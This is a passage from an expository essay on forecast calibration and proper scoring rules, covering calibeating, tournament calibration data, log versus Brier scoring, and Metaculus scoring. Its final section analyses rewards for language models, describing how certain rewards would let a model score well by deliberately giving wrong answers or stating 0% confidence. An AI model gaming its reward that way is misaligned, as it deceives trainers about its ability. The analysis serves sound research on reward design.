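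Simply averaging their reports would miss this and can even spoil calibration. Averaging A's reports with a perfect forecaster's gives 0.75 on every day that it rains and 0.25 on every day that it doesn't.

### Calibration without knowledge

The base-rate forecaster has to know the base rate. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration without knowing anything about the weather, even if an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecaster look bad.

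The forecaster has to randomise. An opponent who could predict every report would make it rain whenever the report was below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, and every label would then be wrong by at least 0.5. If the forecaster draws the report at random, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the result of the draw. Foster and Vohra's later survey gives a short proof that this is enough:

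1. Treat the forecasts as a game in which the forecaster can report only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and tries to keep the calibration loss low. The opponent, who wants it high, chooses the sequence of wet and dry days, possibly at random.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's method, though not the results of any random draws. They could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed report. Over enough days the frequencies would almost match the reports, and the expected calibration loss would be below 1/k.
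3. The minimax theorem for games of this kind says that if the forecaster can do this against every method known in advance, a single randomised strategy does it against all of them.

A good calibration record therefore doesn't prove expertise, and a cleverer test doesn't solve the problem. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a similar result for any test that gives its verdict after a finite number of days and is very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with the same probability. One way around this result is Lance Fortnow and Vohra's fast test, which an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, for which no efficient method is known.

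Proper scores are harder to fake than calibration alone because they include refinement. If the weather alternates between rain and sun, someone who notices the pattern can get a Brier loss of zero, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. But if the weather is as random as a fair coin flip, nobody can expect to do better than 0.25. A score can show which of two forecasters did better on the same days, but Foster and Vohra point out that a score alone can't show whether a forecaster knows the true probabilities. That would require knowing the best achievable score, which depends on those probabilities.

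### Gaining calibration without losing refinement

An expert could use Foster and Vohra's method to become calibrated, but would have to ignore everything they know about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated while still using that knowledge. Doing so is easy in hindsight, as the correction of B's labels showed, but on the day of the forecast nobody knows what the group's final frequency will be.

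Their solution is to replace each report with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same report. If B has said 0.9 on 20 days so far and it rained on 15 of them, the replacement for the next 0.9 is 0.75. In the long run, the replacements' Brier loss is lower than B's by at least B's calibration loss. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". It works even if the weather follows no stable pattern and the frequencies never converge. Unreliable early averages add to the replacements' loss, but this effect becomes negligible as the record grows.

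The new forecasts need not be calibrated, so someone could calibeat them in turn. Foster and Hart also give a randomised procedure that is calibrated and beats the original forecaster by the same margin. They extend their results to beating several forecasters at once.

The results so far use the Brier loss. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) ask whether the guarantees also hold for other proper rules with bounded scores, which excludes the logarithmic rule. They show that if the Brier calibration loss shrinks to zero, so does the calibration loss under every bounded proper rule. Calibeating, however, does not always carry over. They construct two calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other under the Brier rule but not under the spherical rule. As with C and D, this happens because different rules can rank the same two sortings of days differently.

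The simple running average is more robust than calibeating in general. It works for every proper rule whose scores change smoothly with the report. Foster and Hart also give a randomised procedure for all bounded proper rules, which keeps a separate record for each combination of original and new report.

Any decision problem in which someone acts on forecasts defines a proper scoring rule, with that person's loss as the score. The calibration loss under that rule is exactly how much lower the user's average loss would have been if each report had been replaced with the observed frequency of the event when that report was given. People can therefore take calibrated forecasts at face value for any decision, although more refined forecasts might have served them better.

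### What a coherent forecaster expects

Foster and Vohra's result holds for any weather, while an older theorem, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), concerns what forecasters believe about their own records. It applies to a coherent forecaster, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who updates them after seeing each day's weather. Any rule can select the days to check, as long as it decides whether to include each day before the outcome is known. If the selected set keeps growing forever, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days will converge to each other. Selecting the days with forecasts near 30% gives ordinary calibration.

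Dawid thought this had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible person is certain of being calibrated. Yet a coherent forecaster must dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated, however bad their record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days that a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. It seems sensible for them to say 20% the next time they are inclined to say 30%. But a coherent forecaster had already taken the record into account in arriving at 30%, so changing it would mean holding two probabilities for the same event on the same evidence.

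Clients don't face this problem, since the theorem doesn't rule out doubting someone else's forecasts. A forecaster with a persistently bad record does better to treat it as evidence against the whole model than as a reason to adjust the model's forecasts.

Seidenfeld (1985) argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is almost certain of being calibrated in the long run. This is right about what forecasters expect, but two coherent forecasters can both expect to be calibrated when only one of them will be.

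His objection to short-run calibration scores, that they are improper, is stronger. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 80% on Monday and, independently, 20% on Tuesday. Honest reports form two groups of one day each, with an expected calibration loss of 0.16. If the forecaster instead says 50% on both days, there is a 68% chance that exactly one day is wet and the calibration loss is zero. Otherwise the loss is 0.25, so the expected loss is only 0.08. The forecaster halves the expected loss by withholding what they know. The full Brier loss removes this incentive, because saying 50% on both days raises its expected value from 0.16 to 0.25. Calibration is useful for diagnosing what is wrong with a set of forecasts, but a forecaster's reward should depend on the whole score.

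Seidenfeld also warned that surveys can't give a reliable correction unless the researchers consider how the questions are connected. Ten questions that all depend on one election provide much less evidence of overconfidence than ten unrelated ones.

### Calibration in a forecasting tournament

The largest test of calibration among these studies comes from the US government tournament that produced the superforecasters. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They measured confidence as the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely. Average confidence was 65.4%, and the chosen outcome happened 63.3% of the time. This gap of 2.1 points is smaller than the gap of about 9 points in a review of earlier studies,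 most of which did not involve forecasting.

Frequencies were close to confidence over most of the scale, so the small average gap was not mainly the result of large errors cancelling out. The main exception was at the top, where forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time and those made with complete certainty, 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened. Treated as yes/no forecasts, the certain ones have a Brier calibration loss of 0.16², or about 0.026. Averaged over all the forecasts, that adds only 0.002 to the Brier loss, so the most obvious miscalibration in the tournament hardly affected the score.

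The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some of them an hour of training in probability before they started.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

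Training mainly reduced people's confidence, and teamwork mainly made them right more often. The benefit of the training lasted all year. Forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one, and people who rated themselves more expert on a question were not much more accurate. The analysis left out the superforecasters in the second and third years, so it mostly describes ordinary volunteers. They were still unusually well educated, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

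Moore and colleagues also cite a comparison of Brier losses as a sign of impressive calibration. The forecasters averaged 0.14 in the last week of a question, close to the 0.13 that a classic study found for weather forecasters predicting the next day's rain. But two similar totals can include very different amounts of calibration loss, and a question may be easy in its last week because the answer is nearly known. The frequencies at each level of confidence are much better evidence of calibration.

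## Logarithmic or Brier scoring in forecasting tournaments

Metaculus grades its users with a logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open with a Brier score. Both rules are proper, so a forecaster who simply maximises the expected score would report the same probabilities under either. In a passage that Sono quotes, Savage gave this as the reason that comparing proper rules had so far been "surprisingly unproductive".

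Forecasters have limited time and attention, and the scoring rule affects how they use them. Savage imagined asking someone for the chances that a match would end in a win, a loss or a tie. If almost no money changes hands after a tie, the respondent has little reason to think about how likely one is. He concluded that the rule should make people "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know". The rule also affects how honest but imperfect forecasters rank. Of forecasters C and D, one had the better log loss and the other had the better Brier loss.

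### How much each probability counts

Schervish's thresholds, introduced earlier as the costs of different fruit growers, also work as betting prices. Suppose a bookmaker sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, with equal numbers at every price from $0 to $1. A forecaster who reports q has to buy every contract that costs less than q. The profit is q − q²/2 if the event happens and −q²/2 if it doesn't. This profit equals minus half the Brier loss, plus 0.5 if the event happens, and the forecaster's report doesn't affect that 0.5.

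An honest forecaster buys exactly the contracts that look profitable. Reporting too high a probability adds bad bets at prices between the belief and the report, while reporting too low a probability misses good ones. Other proper rules correspond to bookmakers who sell more contracts at some prices than at others. As with Schervish's weights, the number at each price is proportional to the second derivative of the best-score curve G. For the spherical rule, this derivative is 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2). Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report mistakenly puts a minus sign before the second derivative, which would make the logarithmic rule's weights negative.

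| Probability | Brier weight | Logarithmic weight | Spherical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 0.35 |

The table scales each rule so that its weight at 50% is 1. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.01%. This raises the expected Brier loss by about 0.0001 from the honest report's 0.0099, or 1%. It raises the expected log loss by 0.036 from 0.056, or 65%. An insurer covering a $1 million loss who relied on this forecast would calculate a fair premium of $100 instead of $10,000. But the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of rain wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

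Tournaments can also use rules other than these two. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, suggests the spherical rule for finely balanced questions, such as tosses of slightly biased coins. For rare disasters, MacKay describes a rule that gives a score of 1 − q if there is no earthquake and 1 − q + ln q if there is one, where q is the forecast probability of an earthquake. The rule's weight at probability p is 1/p, which is 100 at 1%, 2 at 50% and about 1 at 99%, so the extra weight is only at the low probabilities where forecasts of rare disasters lie.

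### The case for the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay illustrates this with an imaginary football match that Brazil wins against Ghana. One entrant gave 55% to a Brazilian win and 45% to a draw. Another gave 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a Ghanaian win. The entrant who said 55% has the better log score, −0.60 against −0.69. But the entrant who said 50% has the better Brier loss, 0.19 against 0.20 on MacKay's scale, which MacKay finds rather unfair. That entrant's Brier loss is lower because they split the remaining probability between the two results that didn't occur, instead of putting it all on one.

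In 1979 José Bernardo proved that, under some regularity conditions, only the logarithmic score avoids it. For a finite list of three or more outcomes, the argument is short:

1. Suppose the reward for outcome i depends only on the probability qᵢ that the forecaster gave it, and call this reward sᵢ(qᵢ). Propriety requires the honest report to maximise the sum of pᵢ sᵢ(qᵢ) over all reports that add up to 1.
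2. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another can't change the expected score. The product pᵢ sᵢ′(pᵢ) must therefore be the same for every outcome.
3. Hold p₁ fixed and vary p₂, letting the other outcomes absorb the change. The product for outcome 1 stays the same, so the product for outcome 2 must too. It is therefore a constant, a.
4. If the slope of s₂ is a/p₂, then s₂ is a ln p₂ plus a constant. The same holds for the other outcomes.

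Step 3 fails for a yes/no event because p₂ is always 1 − p₁. Every rule then depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome, since that also determines the other probability. Bernardo's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic score in a tournament of yes/no questions.

Even with more outcomes, it is debatable whether a score should ignore near misses. Bernardo argued that anyone judging a scientist's conclusions should consider only the probability the scientist gave to a small interval around the true value. Savage felt that someone who is confident of a win is less wrong if the match ends in a tie than if it ends in a loss. Gneiting and Raftery also question Bernardo's premise, and point out that meteorologists have designed scores that account for distance.

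The logarithmic and Brier scores both ignore how close a forecaster's wrong answers are to the correct one. Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance to the correct temperature, 20°C. One puts the other 50% on 21°C and the other puts it on 35°C. They get the same log score and the same Brier loss. To distinguish between them, an organiser could use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier losses for every question of the form "Will the temperature be at most y degrees?" The forecaster who allowed for 21°C has a loss of 0.25, and the one who allowed for 35°C has a loss of 3.75.

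A stronger argument for the logarithmic score is its link to likelihood, which also applies to yes/no questions. A forecaster's log scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the standard statistical measure of how strongly the evidence favours one over the other.

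The choice between the two rules matters in practice when probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster assigns 1% to each of 300 independent events, which is the true probability, and another assigns 0.01%. If exactly one event happens, the second forecaster has the better Brier loss, but the first has by far the better log score. Overall, the first forecaster scores better 95% of the time under the logarithmic rule and only 80% of the time under the Brier rule.

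The logarithmic score also measures what a gambler would have earned. Suppose a gambler believes that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and a bookmaker offers even odds. Kelly betting, the strategy that makes the gambler's money grow fastest in the long run, is to stake 40% of the bank on heads. Heads then multiplies the bank by 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and tails multiplies it by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). The logarithm of this factor is the gambler's log score minus the bookmaker's. This is a good reason for someone who reinvests everything at every bet to use the logarithmic rule. MacKay warns that the strategy is risky for people who overestimate their advantage, and notes that many gamblers stake only a fraction of the recommended amount. The Brier rule matches a bettor who faces the same supply of contracts every time, however well the previous bets went.

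### The case for the Brier score

In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed four axioms that only the Brier rule satisfies, up to rescaling. Renaming the outcomes shouldn't change the score, and neither should adding an outcome that the forecaster gives zero probability. The rule should be strictly proper. The expected penalty for reporting q when the true distribution is p should equal the expected penalty for reporting p when the true distribution is q.

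The result depends mostly on the symmetry axiom, since Savage had already shown that this axiom singles out the Brier rule for yes/no events. Selten thought that the size of an error shouldn't depend on which of two theories turns out to be true. That is reasonable for a scientist comparing theories with no particular use in mind, but much less so for the insurer, who loses an average of $9,900 on every policy after mistaking a 1% chance for 0.01%. After the opposite mistake, the insurer only charges too much and loses customers. Anyone who knows how people will use the forecasts has no reason to accept the axiom.

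Selten also objected that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities, and to a single outcome that a theory had ruled out. The Brier loss on a yes/no question is at most 1, so one bad miss in 100 questions adds at most 0.01 to the average, whereas the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. In the US government tournament described earlier, roughly 6,000 forecasts expressed complete certainty and were wrong. Each would have had an infinite loss under a logarithmic rule, although people would surely have claimed certainty less often if they had known about the penalty.

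An infinite loss can be reasonable. MacKay compares it to that of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. But tournament questions sometimes resolve unexpectedly because of their wording, or because the organiser relied on an odd source. A forecaster who gave 0.01% to such an outcome may have been right about events and wrong only about how the question would be resolved. The Brier rule penalises this mistake much less, which seems to me a better argument for it than Selten's symmetry.

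Fear of a huge loss may also distort the reports. Young notes in *Scoring Rules* that people may be tempted to err on the side of caution under the logarithmic rule, since it penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Such caution is a mistake under the rule because it lowers their expected score, but Savage advised choosing rules for the people who will use them.

### Limiting the penalty

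Putting a floor under the logarithmic score is the obvious way to limit its penalties, but it makes the score improper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *ALPHABET* for a score that treats any probability below 0.001 as if it were 0.001. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 99.95% chance of happening can only gain by reporting 100%. If the event happens, the report of 100% scores slightly better than the honest one, and if it doesn't, both get the same floored score.

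When a logarithmic score treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, the floor also distorts reports of probabilities slightly above it. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 1 − d gets an expected score of d ln 0.001 by reporting certainty. This is higher than the expected score from an honest report whenever d is below about 0.0027, so anyone who is more than about 99.73% sure maximizes their expected score by reporting 100%.

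A safer method is to limit the reports instead of the scores. If the site accepts no probability above 99.9%, a forecaster who believes 99.95% does best by reporting 99.9%. Forecasters whose beliefs lie within the limits still do best by reporting their true belief. The organiser loses only the ability to distinguish between beliefs outside the limits.

### What the platforms use

Metaculus limits the reports. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, yes/no forecasts have to be between 0.1% and 99.9%, and all the site's scores derive from the logarithmic score. Its Baseline score for a yes/no question works out as

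100 × (1 + log₂ q),

where q is the probability given to what happened. A report of 50% always scores 0. A report of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897. As of November 2023 the median score was +17 and the average was +13, which is what one would expect if a few very bad scores were pulling the average down.

The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, but entrants with negative totals get nothing. Squaring encourages people to answer every question early, but it also makes the prize improper for some entrants. Metaculus acknowledges in its FAQ that those with totals near zero could win slightly more by exaggerating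 their forecasts, but considers the effect small enough to ignore.

The FAQ explains at length why a rule should be proper, and says that Metaculus rescales the log score because users found it unintuitive for scores to be always negative. It does not argue for the logarithmic rule over the Brier rule. According to Young, Good Judgment Open uses the relative Brier score described earlier. The site grew out of a tournament that used Brier scoring, so continuity may explain the choice as well as any theoretical argument does.

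MacKay's mathematics department at York, which runs a prediction tournament for major football competitions, switched from Brier to logarithmic scoring after 2014. Some players then assigned 100% probability to outcomes in the last few matches and finished with a score of minus infinity because at least one of those predictions was wrong.

### How often the ranking changes

Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers argued in 2013, using forecasts of world events, that conclusions can vary greatly across proper rules, even though studies that compare only the popular ones often find little difference. More recently, Ye and colleagues graded eleven language-model forecasters and a reference forecast that gave every possible answer an equal chance, all on the same events. They published both Brier losses and log scores relative to the crowd's forecast. Because the crowd's forecast is the same for everyone,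 subtracting its score doesn't affect the ranking.

The top three were the same under both rules, and 9 of the 66 pairs changed order. One system rose from eighth place under the Brier rule to fourth under the logarithmic rule. The equal-chances forecast came last under the Brier rule but beat two of the language models under the logarithmic rule. Those two models' forecasts contained some information, but they sometimes gave too little probability to what happened. Most of the changes involve differences that could easily be due to chance, so this is better evidence that the top places are robust than that any particular swap is real. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, point out that most earlier tests of language-model forecasting relied mainly on a single measure, which makes this kind of check impossible.

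Luck can matter more than the choice of rule. An earlier example showed how easily a forecaster whose reports are off by 10 percentage points can beat a perfect one over 100 questions with even odds. MacKay calculates that it takes 400 questions to reduce the chance of this to 2%. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but a simple bound still works. If two forecasters' reports typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier losses over N independent questions is at most

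δ/√N.

If two forecasters' scores typically differ by 0.1 per question, the standard error of their average difference over 100 questions is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference in skill. MacKay won the York tournament in 2010 by beating a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds by 0.002 over 64 matches, and he concludes that the win was probably luck. Asking more questions would have made the result more informative, but changing the scoring rule would not have.

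### Rewards for language models

The choice of rule has other consequences when the forecaster also chooses what to forecast. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers and developers adjust it towards those that earn more reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state its confidence q in each answer, and subtracted the Brier loss from the reward.

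A Brier reward alone would be dangerous. The model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and get a perfect score. The bonus of 1 for a correct answer removes this temptation. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This always rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

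With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier loss, the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score, including the bonus, is 0 at p = 0. It falls to a minimum of −0.31 at p = 0.27 and returns to 0 at about p = 0.65. A model that can't find an answer with at least about a 65% chance of being right therefore does better by deliberately giving a wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus completely solves this problem for the unbounded logarithmic score, but that each proper rule with bounded scores has a finite bonus that does. Limiting the stated confidence, as Metaculus does, would also work. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, a bonus of 7 is enough.

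The researchers tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One set of questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
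|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Questions like those in training | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other sets of questions | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets of questions | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training the model on mathematics instead reduced its calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. The comparison in the table somewhat favours the Brier reward, because the other model had never been trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline used a second model trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, so the Brier reward's advantage over it was small, though the Brier reward required only one model instead of two. The Brier-trained model's error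 of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

The training procedure can also undo the benefits of a proper reward. In a common method, the model produces a group of reports on the same question, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues show that the subtraction is harmless but the division changes which report the training favours.

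Suppose the true chance of an event is 20% and the model's reports cluster closely around 20%. Under any smooth proper rule, the rewards then vary about four times as much between reports when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation therefore cuts the relative influence of cases in which the event happens to a quarter of what it should be. Training then pushes the model's reports towards 6%. The factor of four is the same for the Brier and logarithmic rules, so switching between them doesn't help.

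Their experiments on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, fit this calculation. With either rule as the reward, the division worsened both the Brier and log scores, mainly by making the forecasts too extreme. The model still picked the right outcome about as often as before. Without the division, training with a Brier reward on 1,028 past events reduced the model's Brier loss on later events, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626.
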